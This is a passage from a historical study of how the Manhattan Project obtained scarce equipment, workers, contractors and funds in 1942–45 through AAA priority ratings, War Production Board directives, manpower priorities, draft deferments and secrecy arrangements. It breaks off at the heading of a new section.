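According to the District's history, the equipment would not have come in time without the higher rating. The history gives no delivery dates with this claim, so it is impossible to say how many weeks the rating saved, but it is clear how the rating sped up delivery. None of the AA-1 orders can have been the District's, because it had no authority to issue that rating until 12 February. General Electric therefore had a great deal of other customers' work that it could postpone, and the AAA rating obliged it to do so.

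### Plants full of the District's own orders

A year later the District had the opposite problem at the Thordarson Electric Company in Chicago. Thordarson made transformers, chokes and filters for electrical equipment, and by the spring of 1944 nearly every section of the project was buying from it. The District believed no other company in the country matched the quality of its products, many of which Thordarson had designed specially for the project. More than 100 of the District's orders there carried AAA ratings.

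Contractors and area officers all pressed Thordarson for their own goods, and each said his job was the most important in the war. The company could not tell from the ratings which transformer was holding up a plant and which could wait. The confusion was worse because it reported to the WPB's Radio and Radar Division, whose officials knew nothing about the AAA ratings because they had not issued them.

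This factory's queue was inflated like the one in the hypothetical pump plant, but a single customer had caused it. AAA ratings were rare nationally but common in this factory.

A still higher rating would not have helped, because the District's contractors would all have asked for it too. Someone had to rank their orders. After several visits, officers from Washington and the Chicago area office sorted out the orders with a mixture of priorities and directives, and for about twelve months the District scheduled virtually everything the plant made. Deliveries became generally satisfactory. Officers occasionally let some production go elsewhere after a thorough investigation, so the District was now deciding when other programmes could have some of the plant's output.

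The District made a similar arrangement at Leeds and Northrup in Philadelphia, where its orders took up a large percentage of the plant's production and came from almost every part of the project. From June 1944 until late 1945, the District closely controlled everything the plant made. The work needed somebody with technical knowledge, so the company assigned one of its senior officials, E. B. Estabrook, to coordinate schedules, priorities and labour for the District. AAA orders at the plant averaged more than $100,000 a month for over two years, roughly a twentieth of the District's monthly total.

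At the Duriron Company in Dayton, Ohio, the plant's capacity limited what the District could get. In the summer of 1944 the District needed so many valves that it reserved about 95 per cent of the company's capacity for machining alloy steel, as well as a considerable part of the foundry. Taking the rest of the machining capacity would have given it only about a twentieth more machine time. Other customers wanted the plant for work on high-octane petrol, chemicals for heavy ammunition and rayon tyre cord, and their representatives met the District's in Washington and Dayton to settle the conflicts. Until July 1945 the District kept a representative in the plant who helped with the schedule and also looked for materials, production equipment and labour, which could raise the plant's output.

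Sometimes a whole industry was working at capacity. In the spring of 1944 the Fulton Sylphon Company of Knoxville, Tennessee, a leading maker of metal bellows, fell behind on orders that the project badly needed. The District could not turn to Fulton Sylphon's competitors because its own orders had tied them up too. The District put a representative in the Knoxville plant for eight months.

### Three hundred machinists at Allis-Chalmers

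The clearest failure of the AAA rating came at Allis-Chalmers, a Milwaukee machinery maker that was building blowers for K-25, the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge. K-25 enriched uranium by pumping it as a gas through a long series of stages, each of which slightly raised the share of the wanted isotope. The main series had 2,892 stages, according to the Manhattan District's history of the plant's construction, so the plant needed thousands of blowers. Allis-Chalmers built them at the government-owned Hawley plant, where it also made electrical reactors for K-25. These are components used with transformers, not nuclear reactors.

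Production was lagging badly in July 1943 and again in March 1944. When the District pressed for deliveries, the company replied that work for other customers was getting in the way. The response then went through several stages:

1. The WPB froze the schedule. Allis-Chalmers was to deliver 810 blowers by 10 August and 120 reactors a month from April to July.
2. On 5 April 1944 the District issued AAA ratings for $2.5 million of blowers and $7.3 million of reactors.
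3. By July it was evident that the company would miss the schedule, so the WPB issued an overriding directive.
4. Production was still unsatisfactory. In late July representatives of the company, the District, the WPB, the Navy and the Maritime Commission met in Milwaukee and concluded that the Hawley plant needed about 300 more machinists.
5. On 4 August a further directive transferred the machinists from the main Allis-Chalmers plant. It also covered the 4,880 blowers still on order and set a production schedule that ran until March 1945.

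The two certificates of 5 April came to $9.8 million, about an eighth of the value of all the AAA ratings the District issued and more than all its AAA certificates for the five months from October 1944. They failed because the Hawley plant did not have enough machinists. By the summer it was working entirely on the District's blowers, so it had no other customers' work for an AAA rating to displace.

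The machinists were working on other orders elsewhere in the same company. The directive covered how Allis-Chalmers should divide its workforce between two plants, which a rating on the blowers did not. The Navy and the Maritime Commission probably attended the meeting because the main plant was doing work for them. If so, they gave up some of its output.

K-25's first, barely enriched product came later than planned, but the plant reached the higher concentrations on or ahead of schedule. The trouble at Allis-Chalmers may have contributed to the late start, as may other problems common in untried plants, but the Allis-Chalmers trouble cannot have delayed the later stages for long.

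### Directives in use

The District relied on directives for two reasons. Plants were crowded, and under the WPB's scheduling order of February 1943, an AAA rating could not alter a frozen schedule, so the District had to ask the WPB to change it.

The Manhattan District described itself as the greatest single beneficiary of directives in the war effort. The WPB's Steel Division issued about 1,200 directives in a top class, Series 5, to mills and foundries solely for the District's benefit. In April 1943 the Liaison Office opened a branch next door to the WPB's Special Ratings Division, which handled goods outside the controlled schedules. More than 1,000 overriding directives went through that division, and its staff usually approved them within a few hours. According to the history, several thousand orders adjusted frozen schedules for the District between February 1943 and November 1945.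 Its opening summary gives only "hundreds" of special directives, so the larger total is best treated as an estimate.

The history reprints five directives, which show what the WPB could tell a company to do.

| Date | Manufacturer | What the WPB ordered | Orders that had to give way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 October 1944 | Weston Electrical Instrument, Newark | Deliver all outstanding items for three District contractors by agreed dates | All others |
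| 20 October 1944 | Imperial Brass, Chicago | Make 11,900 brass cocks for a District contractor, in dated batches until February | All except District orders already on a satisfactory schedule |
| 4 January 1945 | Bridgeport Machine, Connecticut | Deliver three milling machines in mid-January | Any, including those with a higher rating or urgency standing |
| 4 January 1945 | Automatic Transportation, Chicago | Send Oak Ridge one industrial truck from the February schedule | A paper company's order for the same truck |
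| 20 April 1945 | Carnegie-Illinois Steel, Pittsburgh | Ship steel bars to Allis-Chalmers in May | All except other Series 5 orders for the same product |

The exception for Imperial Brass dealt with the kind of confusion that had arisen at Thordarson. The cocks were to go ahead of other customers' work without delaying other District orders that were already on time. A directive could rank the District's own orders, which AAA ratings could not do, and it could also set a realistic delivery date. Weston itself had named the dates in its directive at meetings with the WPB and the Army on the two days before it was issued.

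The harm to other customers was sometimes small and easy to see. West Virginia Pulp and Paper lost its February truck to Oak Ridge and took Oak Ridge's place in the March schedule. The one-month delay probably did little harm. The steel directive could do more damage, and it included a request that the mill report any appreciable delay to other orders.

A manufacturer with an AAA order could pass the rating down to the foundry and the mill, but Weston and Imperial Brass could not extend their directives to suppliers. If Imperial Brass had run short of metal, the WPB would have had to send another directive to the firm that supplied it, just as it wrote to Carnegie-Illinois about the steel for Allis-Chalmers. The rating therefore remained useful after directives had become common, especially when the shortage was two or three firms back from the District's own supplier.

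By May 1944 some conflicts were taking too long to settle even with directives. Colonel F. R. Denton of the Army Service Forces reported that the District had obtained almost everything on time through normal procedure, its AAA authority and scheduling directives, but that the delay in a few recent cases had been serious. He therefore set up an emergency procedure. If Groves or the head of the Liaison Office signed a request as an emergency, the Army's representative at the WPB was to seek a favourable decision within 24 hours. If he failed, he was to appeal at once and try to win the appeal within another 24 hours. A conflict with the Navy went to the executive committee of the Army and Navy Munitions Board, and a conflict with a civilian programme went to the executive vice chairman of the WPB.

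According to the District's history, this arrangement ensured that the order was scheduled as required, whatever the conflict with other programmes. Denton's memorandum asked only for favourable action "if possible" and left the decision on appeal to officials who also answered for other programmes. The District had gained a very fast hearing and an advocate, but those officials could still formally rule against it.

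### First call on electricity for Hanford

The WPB used the same instrument to protect the electricity supply at Hanford, where the plutonium works was ready to operate in the summer of 1944. The District judged that even a short interruption would be disastrous. The Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that supplied the site, first took practical precautions, and engineers installed automatic relays and switches to reduce the risk of a failure. But an unusual emergency might still have left Bonneville without enough power for Hanford and all its other customers.

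In September 1944, after meetings with the District, the Army and Bonneville, the WPB directed Bonneville, in a power shortage, to use its installed facilities to meet Hanford's needs before those of any other customer, "regardless of contractual obligations". Without that order, officials would have had to argue during the shortage over which customers to supply first, since all of them had contracts.

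The occasion to use the directive never arose, so in practice it added nothing to Hanford's supply and, as far as the record goes, took nothing from other users. It served as insurance, which a private customer could have obtained only if the supplier and its other customers had agreed in advance to go without.

### Second-hand machine tools

Machine tools had their own queue, and from March 1943 the District held a high place in it, with an urgency standing of "No. 1 – Miscellaneous". In June the WPB also exempted the District from a rule requiring the Board to investigate and approve each purchase of machine tools and other capital equipment. But tool makers' schedules were frozen too, and the District often needed a diversion or a directive to get a new tool on time.

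The District therefore bought, leased or borrowed used machine tools wherever it could. During the project it obtained about 5,000 new tools and 4,000 used ones, including 17 from England. According to the history, the District found at least a dozen used tools for every request it made to the WPB for faster delivery of a new one. If that ratio and the total of 4,000 are right, it made no more than about 330 requests, and the great majority of its new tools arrived without such a request.

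The best-documented case began early in 1944, when Los Alamos needed 70 machine tools almost immediately, including boring mills, lathes, grinders and power saws. All were in great demand elsewhere, and manufacturers quoted delivery times of four to six months. The Liaison Office could have sought to override other orders and divert their tools to Los Alamos, but it expected this to hurt other important programmes, so it searched the country for usable tools. It learned from the Navy and the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a government lending agency, that the Brewster Aeronautical plant on Long Island, which had hundreds of tools, was having its aircraft contracts cancelled.

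Other agencies also wanted the tools at the Brewster plant. The District stationed an officer there to stop anyone else from removing the ones on its list, and Army trucks waited outside for permission to load. Meanwhile, the Liaison Office held many meetings, particularly with the Navy, where it conceded some points and helped rival claimants find what they needed elsewhere. It got all 70 tools for Los Alamos and later took more for Oak Ridge. The tools it moved from Brewster were worth $600,000 in all.

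The District got these tools from another programme that had just released them, so no manufacturer had to postpone anyone's order. It beat its competitors by hearing about the tools early and sending an officer to the site. A private buyer might have done the same, but would hardly have had Army trucks on hand or ready access to the Navy officials whose contracts were ending.

### Metal allotments and Treasury silver

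The Controlled Materials Plan relied on quarterly forecasts, and the District forecast poorly because it was planning, designing, buying and building parts of the same plant at the same time. A design change in the middle of a quarter could alter the amount of steel, copper or aluminium it needed. The District repeatedly asked for emergency allotments of one metal and returned surpluses of another at the end of the quarter.

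The District reported that it could always obtain the allotments it required. Other agencies had to trim their programmes to fit their allotments, but a wrong forecast caused the District only some extra paperwork. Its surpluses probably disadvantaged others, who could not use the surplus metal until the District returned it at the end of a quarter. In May 1944 the WPB simplified the procedure by giving construction projects blanket allotments and dropping the detailed accounts.

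The District avoided competing for copper by borrowing silver from the Treasury. Y-12, the electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge, separated uranium isotopes with giant magnets, and using copper for their coils would have taken it from other programmes, above all artillery shells. Silver conducts electricity even better than copper, and Time's *Silver in Overalls* put the unused stock, built up over years of government buying, at about 42,000 tons. The District first asked for about 6,000 tons, but additions to the plant raised the loan to about 14,700. According to Reed, in *Bullion to B-fields*, contractors melted and cast more than 14,000 tons of it into magnet coils and busbars, the heavy bars that carry current, between October 1942 and September 1944. The Treasury got almost all of it back after the war; Y-12's *Our Hidden Past* records that the last 67 tons stayed in use until 1970. The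 loan required high-level approval and armed guards, but no priority rating. Y-12 still faced continuing shortages of electronic tubes, generators and regulators, according to Atomic Archive.

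## How the project obtained workers and companies, 1942–1945

The AAA rating applied only to goods, so the project could not use it to bring electricians to Hanford, keep them there, or move the 300 machinists at Allis-Chalmers. Separate government agencies allocated workers and had their own ranking of the programmes competing for them.

The project's contractors employed 125,310 people in June 1944, according to the Manhattan District's history of its personnel programme. About 84,500 of them worked on construction and 40,800 in the plants and laboratories. Construction employment had peaked at about 90,000 in April.

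The contractors had to hire far more workers than they needed at any one time, because so many left. Hanford's construction force peaked at about 43,800, and turnover there averaged 20 per cent a month from April to June 1944. At that rate, the contractors needed nearly 9,000 new workers a month to keep the force at its peak. Turnover among construction workers at Oak Ridge was 17 per cent a month from February to April. Operators left less often, and Tennessee Eastman, which ran the electromagnetic plant, had a turnover rate of 6.6 per cent early in 1945.

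### The War Manpower Commission

Roosevelt created the War Manpower Commission in April 1942 to steer workers towards the most important war jobs. By the end of the year it controlled the United States Employment Service, which ran job offices across the country, and the Selective Service System, which ran the draft. A December 1942 executive order required employers to hire through the Employment Service unless the Commission's chairman directed otherwise. It also let him take lawful steps to stop a firm from keeping a worker whom a more essential employer needed more urgently. From April 1943 he could freeze workers in essential jobs.

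An employer could refuse a certificate of availability to a worker who left while the firm still needed him, and without one he was not supposed to get another job for sixty days. This helped the District keep its own workers but made it harder to recruit from other war plants. The District's history says the rule "technically" kept people out of other jobs, and the turnover at Hanford suggests that it did not stop many who were determined to leave.

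### First call on people looking for work

Early in 1943 Oak Ridge ran short of unskilled labourers. By June it needed about 300 at once, but the labourers' union had too few members to supply them. The site was in danger of falling behind schedule. In July Patterson, the Under Secretary of War, pressed the project's case for manpower.

The Commission gave the project an informal priority, the first of its kind in the war. It sent a special representative to the site and opened six southern states that still had spare labour to recruitment: Alabama, Florida, Georgia, Mississippi, South Carolina and Tennessee. The Employment Service there sent applicants to the project's interviewer before offering them any other job. The representative could also release men from non-essential employers, even if the employers objected. When the six states could not supply enough men, the Commission extended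 the search to neighbouring areas. It authorised a similar nationwide plan for Hanford because Hanford's own region had a severe labour shortage.

A formal system of manpower priorities began in key West Coast cities in September 1943 and covered the country by July 1944. The Commission gave the District its Number 1 priority in June 1944. Under rules issued in November, local offices sorted employers' requests for workers into five priority categories and offered applicants category 1 jobs first. Normally only a national official could put a request in category 1, but local officials could put the District's requests there, and those requests came first within the category.

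Officials based these decisions partly on the National Production Urgency List, which a WPB committee issued throughout the war. Every issue gave the project Urgency Rating I, the highest, according to the Manhattan District's priorities history. Like AAA, the rating stayed effective because few others held it. On the list of May 1945, only the District and certain aircraft carriers had Rating I, and the District prevailed when a conflict arose.

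The project had first call on applicants but still had to persuade them. An applicant who didn't want to work in the desert could refuse and ask what else was available. Hanford hired more than 9,000 people between 20 November and 20 December 1943. The Employment Service's own staff recruited only 12 per cent of them, and paid recruiters brought in the rest. The paid recruiters worked in the Employment Service's offices, on routes the Commission had set, but they could spend all their time describing one employer's jobs.

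### The letter of May 1944

By the spring of 1944 Washington had received conflicting reports of labour trouble at both big sites. On 2 May Patterson signed a letter that called the District's projects the most urgent and most important activities in the country and stated that their timely completion had priority "above that of any other activity". Lawrence Appley, deputy chairman of the War Manpower Commission, countersigned it.

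The letter sent a small team to Oak Ridge to find and correct any labour problem delaying construction, and a similar team went to Hanford. The Oak Ridge team reported on 23 May that the site needed about 2,300 more labourers, 700 of them critically. Even so, it found no serious problem that called for extraordinary efforts, praised the officers in charge and recommended that the team be disbanded. The Commission's representative had returned to Washington before his colleagues wrote the report, and one of its two signatories was a labour officer of the District.

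The team was too confident about electricians. It expected Oak Ridge to need hundreds more that summer and left the union to find them, although Hanford had priority over Oak Ridge for the same men. Less than a month later, Patterson wrote that a critical shortage of electricians was "seriously hampering construction" at both sites. This is the clearest evidence that a lack of workers delayed the plants' construction. Patterson wrote this seven weeks after he and Appley had put the project above everything else in the country, so low priority did not cause the shortage.

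### Borrowing 2,500 electricians

Hanford and Oak Ridge needed 2,500 more electricians to finish on schedule. Patterson, Groves and Edward J. Brown, president of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers, agreed on a plan to borrow them from other employers. The War Department announced the plan in June 1944 with the support of the National Electrical Contractors' Association.

The department asked electricians at construction firms, utilities and electrical shops to take at least 90 days' leave. It paid their rail fares both ways and $2.50 a day for expenses while they travelled. At Hanford they earned $100.65 for a 54-hour week, and at Oak Ridge $105 for 60 hours. The department asked employers to keep the men's jobs open and preserve their seniority. Patterson would sign a certificate of war service for each man who completed his 90 days, and employers would get a letter of recognition.

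The plan brought in the electricians, and the District kept it going to replace men who left. No official ordered anyone to take part. The union mattered as much as the department, because its local branches knew where the men were, handed out the tickets and travel money, and could vouch for the job. Oak Ridge had a bad name among electricians from an earlier rush, when living conditions were much worse, but a man could now try it for three months without giving up his job at home.

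### Machinists released over their employers' protests

The District recruited machinists and toolmakers more forcefully. Patterson told the Commission that a highly secret military project needed a relatively small number of skilled workers, and in October 1943 the Commission instructed its regional directors to help. Recruiters were to seek the employer's consent first, but if he refused, local officials could issue the certificate of availability themselves "without further question", even if he was doing urgent war work.

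The War Department made some concessions in return:

- Recruiters would take no more than a reasonable number of people with a critical skill from one firm.
- An employer who lost a valuable worker would receive a letter explaining the need as far as security allowed.
- When the job was over, the worker would get a certificate valid only for his old employer, if security permitted.

The last of these protected the employer at the expense of the worker, who could not use the project to get a better job elsewhere.

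Late in 1944 Los Alamos needed about 190 more machinists and toolmakers. The District sent out teams, each with an Army officer, a recruiter and a security agent, which found the men within a month. The same authority covered scientists and managers. Large chemical companies released many key people when the District explained that the war effort needed them. If a company refused, the Commission could still release the employee, provided the District insisted that he would contribute more to the war by working for it.

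These releases overrode the employer, much as the WPB could divert valves from one customer to another, but the machinist still had to accept the offer.

### Pay and hours

Federal wage controls limited how far contractors could outbid other employers. The Department of Labor based construction rates on local practice, so unskilled pay at Oak Ridge was very low. Labourers there started at 50 cents an hour in 1942 and got 57½ cents from July 1943, while Hanford paid a dollar because farm workers nearby earned at least that much.

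In May 1944 the labourers' union at Oak Ridge asked the Wage Adjustment Board, which ruled on building workers' pay, for about 75 cents an hour. The War Department admitted that there was an acute shortage of labourers and that contractors were using craftsmen for some of the labourers' work at roughly twice the wage. But it opposed the increase, arguing that higher pay would do little for recruitment and would increase absenteeism. The Board calculated that a labourer living at the site could send his family at most about $20 a week, and considered his pay substandard. The District was therefore using its priority over other employers partly as a substitute for higher pay.

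Officials relaxed the pay rules for people who were harder to replace. They approved unusually high pay rates for Hanford's operators as a rare exception necessary for the war. University scientists probably received the largest increases. The District thought some of their salaries were too high but paid them because the project could not succeed without these men.

Longer hours were another way to raise earnings. DuPont cut the working week at Hanford from 58 hours to 48 on 1 August 1943, against Groves's advice, and turnover rose sharply among electricians, steamfitters and other scarce trades. In September Groves ordered a 54-hour week. Turnover fell and recruitment improved. Only 2 per cent of the people who resigned from construction at Hanford in the spring of 1944 gave wages as the reason, while 26 per cent gave illness and 19 per cent said they wanted to move elsewhere. But the rise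 in turnover after DuPont cut hours is better evidence of how much pay mattered, because the District collected the stated reasons in interviews meant to talk people out of leaving, and a worker who had found better pay may have preferred to mention his health.

In April 1944, interviewers at Oak Ridge spoke to 1,233 labourers who meant to leave and persuaded 715 to stay. Contractors also appealed to patriotism. In December 1944, two wounded soldiers addressed a lunchtime crowd at Oak Ridge and asked the men to stay until the job was finished. In March 1945, a committee at K-25 announced that workers had given $162,000, apparently their pay for two Sundays, to buy the Army a bomber. It told those who had not yet handed in their cheques that they were "honor-bound" to do so.

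### The draft

The draft threatened the project because so many of its scientists and technicians were young. Only a local draft board could defer a man, and it had to judge each case individually because the law forbade deferments for whole groups. Employers also couldn't explain why they needed a particular man, because the work was secret.

Until late 1943 the District mostly left its contractors to deal with the draft boards, though Groves himself supported deferments for 31 young scientists and technicians. The boards then began drafting fathers, who had been the contractors' main source of replacements. In December the District took over the deferment requests. Its staff screened every application, a panel of three Army officers reviewed doubtful ones, and the District Engineer sent his recommendation to the draft board. He had no authority over the boards, but they usually agreed with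 him. From January to May 1944 they deferred 566 of the project's scientists under 22, an age group for which deferments otherwise required a state director's exception. From February to August 1945 the District certified more than 5,700 deferments under a quota of 6,000.

By the end of 1946 it had approved 61,219 applications, including 13,560 renewals, so the total counts some people more than once. The District recorded only one case in which it failed to keep a draft-eligible employee whom a contractor needed.

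If the District could not or would not support a worker's deferment, it could let the Army draft him and then get him back. In May 1943 it set up the Special Engineer Detachment, with places for 334 enlisted men, so that essential technicians could return to the same work in uniform. By August 1945 the District had selected more than 3,500 scientific and technical soldiers, many from Army training programmes and camps. It kept them in the Army partly for security and partly because discharging them into civilian jobs in wartime would have caused resentment. The Navy also lent about 145 officers, mainly to Tennessee Eastman, which could not find enough engineers.

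The District also used the draft to discipline workers, relying more on the threat of induction than on induction itself. This was its most coercive power over individual workers. From May 1944 it urged contractors to seek deferments even for men whom the Army had rejected or found fit only for limited service. Of its 38,487 original deferment applications, 14,904 were for such men. They had little to fear from ordinary conscription, but under a regulation of December 1944, a man who left his job without his draft board's consent could be inducted even if he had failed the medical standard. The stated purpose was to control job-changing, absence, lateness, idleness and unauthorised strikes. The District wrote that it did this through "its own interpretation" of the rule.

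### How the main contractors came in

The companies that designed, built and ran the plants joined the project by agreement. DuPont took on Hanford. The engineering firm M. W. Kellogg designed K-25 through a new subsidiary, Kellex, and Union Carbide operated it. Tennessee Eastman, part of Eastman Kodak, operated Y-12.

DuPont was the hardest company to persuade. Its executives knew little nuclear physics, doubted that the process would work on an industrial scale and feared an accident. Groves wrote in his memoir that he visited the company's president, Walter Carpenter, in November 1942 and told him that Roosevelt, the Secretary of War and the Army Chief of Staff all considered the work of the utmost importance. DuPont's board agreed to take it on. Accusations of profiteering after the First World War had hurt the company, so it declined a profit and took a fee of one dollar on top of its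 costs. In return, the government protected it against losses and claims arising from the work. DuPont did not want to stay in the atomic business, and General Electric replaced it at Hanford in September 1946.

The other companies accepted more ordinary terms. Union Carbide's fee for operating K-25 began at $75,000 a month. Tennessee Eastman received $22,500 a month plus a sum for each "racetrack", the engineers' name for the large ovals of magnets and separation tanks at Y-12. Kellogg began work without guaranteeing that its plant would succeed.

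Construction and operating contracts were generally cost-plus-fixed-fee. The government repaid a company's approved costs and added a fee agreed in advance, so the company did not lose money even if the plant cost twice the estimate. The District also paid for recruiting trips and workers' travel. The team that visited Oak Ridge in May 1944 complained that construction contractors on these terms had left the job of finding workers to the Army.

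None of these companies joined the project under a legal order, although the draft act of 1940 allowed the President to place obligatory orders with manufacturers and take over plants that refused them. Groves needed the companies to commit their best people to work that nobody had done before, and that was difficult to enforce. Seizing DuPont's factories would not have made its engineering department willing to do the work. DuPont moved experienced managers to the project from its other businesses, and Tennessee Eastman brought people from its plant at Kingsport and from Kodak's in Rochester.

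Once a company signed, the relationship became less equal. Groves could order DuPont to lengthen the working week, and Army agencies had to approve wage schedules. The company also gained advantages no private customer could have given. The District helped 344 contractors and subcontractors with the draft, including firms that also worked for other agencies. When Union Carbide objected to letting a union steward represent its employees in grievances, Colonel Nichols ruled in March 1945 that it did not have to deal with the unions at all.

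### Who could refuse

How much compulsion the project used depended on whom it was dealing with.

| Person or firm | What the government could do | What they could still refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Someone looking for work | Offer the project's jobs first | The job |
| A machinist in another war plant | Release him to the project | The move |
| That machinist's employer | Override his objection | Nothing, if the District insisted |
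| An electrician | Offer pay, fares and 90 days' leave | The request |
| A man liable to the draft | Defer him, draft him, or draft him and assign him to the project | Very little |
| A supplier of pumps or valves | Impose a rating or a directive | Almost nothing |
| DuPont or Union Carbide | Appeal to duty, repay costs, cover losses | The contract |

Compulsion fell mostly on people and firms outside the project, such as employers who lost toolmakers and customers who had to wait for valves. Young men were the main exception. The District relied on consent to obtain the rest of its workforce and its principal companies, but it had advantages that other employers lacked. Its recruiters worked in government offices and spoke to applicants first, and the Under Secretary of War signed the request for electricians.

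Money accounted for part of that consent, and a rich private company could have paid the same wages, fares and fees. But it would have found it much harder to match the protection against losses that DuPont received. Nobody in 1942 knew how bad an accident at a plutonium plant might be, so a promise to cover the losses was only as good as the promisor's ability to pay for a disaster of unknown size.

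## How a secret project used public powers, 1942–1945

Wartime officials rationed scarce goods by comparing their uses. An official deciding whether a transformer should go to a destroyer or to a factory in Tennessee needed to know what the factory was for and what would happen if the transformer came late. The Manhattan District could not explain this fully without revealing that the United States was trying to build an atomic bomb. If it explained vaguely, the official had no reason to put the factory first.

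The programme's leaders turned to the Army in 1942 partly because they thought it was best prepared to enforce secrecy in wartime, according to *Security and the Manhattan Project*, part of a history of American counterintelligence. But the Army had to deal with the civilian WPB over factories, and with other agencies over railways and workers. The District believed it could not give these agencies significant details of its work, so in August 1942 it set up the Washington Liaison Office to deal with them. In most of the arrangements that followed, the agencies accepted an officer's assurance without an explanation.

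### An ordinary rating as cover

The project's base rating appeared on all its ordinary purchase orders, where any supplier's clerk could read it. In 1942 the rating was AA-3, the same as for other war construction, so an order for cement or nails for Oak Ridge looked much like an order for an army camp. Purchase orders also had to carry a symbol for the end use of the goods. The project used USA-6.90, which met the requirement without revealing to the supplier what the plant would make. Later increases in the base rating did not make the project stand out, because other construction projects received them too.

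The Manhattan District later wrote that the AA-3 rating had greatly helped security. The letters that set the rating in July 1942 do not mention secrecy, so the officers may have come to value the disguise it provided only after failing to get a better rating.

The disguise worked best for ordinary goods. A manufacturer who received an AAA order from a building contractor would have known the job was unusual, because he saw so few such orders. Anyone in Washington with the national totals for the winter of 1944–45 could also have seen that one engineer district was receiving a large share of the AAA ratings.

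### AAA ratings without the usual explanation

The WPB wanted a detailed justification each time the District used an AAA rating, but the District could not supply one without revealing information about the project. They agreed that the Washington Liaison Officer, Lieutenant Colonel A. C. Johnson, would authorise the ratings on his own. He held the post from August 1942 until March 1946, so the other agencies dealt with the same man for the rest of the war.

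Johnson still had to report the ratings he issued, and he was in constant touch with the WPB's chief of priorities and the head of the Army's special ratings section. These officials could see how often he used the rating and complain when the District's orders disrupted other production, as they often did. But they could not easily judge whether a particular valve was worth delaying someone else's work, since that depended on what the valve was for.

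Officials used a similar method to rank plants that needed workers. The May 1945 issue of the National Production Urgency List did not describe what the District made. The chairman of the local committee in charge could give a plant the District's top rating only after the Army's representative stated that Johnson had recommended it. The committee therefore did not need to know why the plant mattered, and a manufacturer could not claim the rating by hinting at secret work.

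The Navy had the same arrangement for four secret projects, listed as A, B, Cadillac and ALMA. Its officials in Washington vouched for the plants, as Johnson did for the District's plants. Secret programmes could fit into the ordinary system for allocating workers if a military department backed them.

The WPB's Special Ratings Division approved the District's directives quickly, which the District attributed to the division's better understanding of the project. Unlike other parts of the WPB, the division's staff knew that the District's requests were genuine and urgent, though they probably did not know about the bomb.

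### When officials did not know what they were delaying

Secrecy also kept the project off some of the lists that protected important war work, and it prevented the District from answering the publicity for rival programmes that Patterson complained about in January 1944. Supporters of landing craft and high-octane petrol could explain publicly why they needed pumps and steel.

The Manhattan District's arrangement for issuing AAA ratings added to the confusion at the Thordarson transformer plant in Chicago because it bypassed the War Production Board (WPB) division that supervised the plant. The division did not know which orders had the highest priority, so it could hardly sort out the schedule. The WPB and several of the District's contractors asked the District to step in.

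In the winter of 1944–45, conditions on the eastern railways became so bad that the Office of Defense Transportation, the agency in charge of wartime traffic, several times temporarily stopped all non-essential freight in the eastern half of the country. The agency could have exempted an openly important programme by name, but the District's work was too secret and too varied for a blanket exemption. Its freight ranged from building materials to special machinery and came from many firms.

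The District therefore got its freight through the embargoes one railway car at a time. It warned all its area offices about each embargo and told them to report any stopped cars immediately. It then certified that the cars were needed, and the Army's Transportation Corps told the railways to move them. The District recorded no delays caused by the embargoes. The method took staff time and depended on an Army organisation that could instruct railways without explaining the cargo.

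A natural gas shortage that winter exposed a more serious gap. In late December 1944 and January 1945, severe cold in the Middle West increased the demand for heating, froze valves in the supply mains, and formed frost inside the pipes that restricted the flow. The WPB had classified factories by their importance to the war to decide whose gas to cut off first. Two classes ranked above Class VII, the highest normal class: VII-A, for especially urgent users, and VII-B, for vital manufacturers where even a short shutdown would interrupt a long process.

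The District had not emphasised its connection with its suppliers, so the officials who classified these companies did not know how much the project depended on them. A quick survey found seven companies essential to the project that the WPB had not classified properly. They included the valve maker Duriron, National Carbon in West Virginia and Corning Glass in New York. The Army Service Forces arranged for the production urgency committee to send investigators to the plants immediately.

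The investigators did not give every plant the top class for all its gas. Republic Steel went into Class VII because it could use coke-oven gas instead. National Carbon used 2.4 million cubic feet a day, of which 960,000 went into VII-B and the rest into VII-A. Two small users, the fan maker Propellair and the Allis-Chalmers plant at Norwood, Ohio, received VII-B. The District reported no shutdowns at the seven plants, but they had risked one until somebody noticed the mistake. A firm working openly on aircraft engines could have cited its contracts when the WPB first drew up the classes.

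### Orders for a Canadian reactor

The Liaison Office also used its position to help the Canadian government build NRX, a research reactor at Chalk River, Ontario, that was part of a joint atomic programme with Britain. The reactor needed materials and equipment from American factories. In June 1944 Groves set up a liaison with the Canadian project, with the approval of Sir James Chadwick, the British physicist in charge of the joint work in Canada.

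The District gave NRX the same priority as its own plants, above all other war work. The Liaison Office itself followed up a great many of the orders and arranged priority for air shipments. It also handled applications to the WPB for ratings, directives, places on production schedules and permission to buy. Throughout, it concealed the link with the Canadian project from manufacturers and other government agencies.

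American officials had been told that the Manhattan District was the country's most urgent programme, though they did not know why. With NRX, they did not know they were helping a Canadian reactor, so they could not judge whether they should. The case shows how much the Liaison Office could get officials to do because they had come to trust it.

### Money under other headings

The project also needed money from Congress, whose members normally expected to know what they were paying for. On 28 December 1942 Roosevelt approved a programme that eventually cost more than $2 billion, according to Atomic Archive, although the report he had received itemised only $500 million.

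Patterson (1945) wrote in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* that the project's money came from the appropriations of the Corps of Engineers and from a fund called "Expediting Production", which he supervised. Both also covered plenty of ordinary military spending. When the War Department asked for more, Patterson and General George Marshall, the Army Chief of Staff, told a House subcommittee in closed sessions that the large amounts were for a secret project, which they described only in general terms.

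Seven or eight leaders in Congress learned more early in 1944, according to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, an interview with the *New York Times* reporter Catie Edmondson. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, and Vannevar Bush briefed them on the bomb, requested $800 million to be hidden under "expediting production", and asked them to discourage debate. One senator got his invitation by telephone an hour beforehand, with instructions not to tell even his staff where he was going. Edmondson searched the floor debates in both chambers and found no real discussion of the item.

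Edmondson's account needs to be treated with some caution. The historian Barton Bernstein, quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *How Not To Do History, by The New York Times* (2024), criticised her newspaper article for errors and for presenting as a discovery what historians had long known. But Patterson's memorandum confirms the main points, including the "Expediting Production" money and Stimson's talk with House Speaker Sam Rayburn and other leaders about a year earlier.

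More members of Congress knew something about the project than is popularly believed. In February 1945 Patterson told a House subcommittee that it had already cost $1.2 billion. The subcommittee's members knew they were financing something enormous and secret. They asked several questions that he declined to answer, and showed no opposition to the transfer of funds he wanted. Scientific American's *What Was the Manhattan Project?*, by contrast, quotes an expert who describes Congress and the press as in the dark, apart from one or two key senators.

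### Truman and Engel

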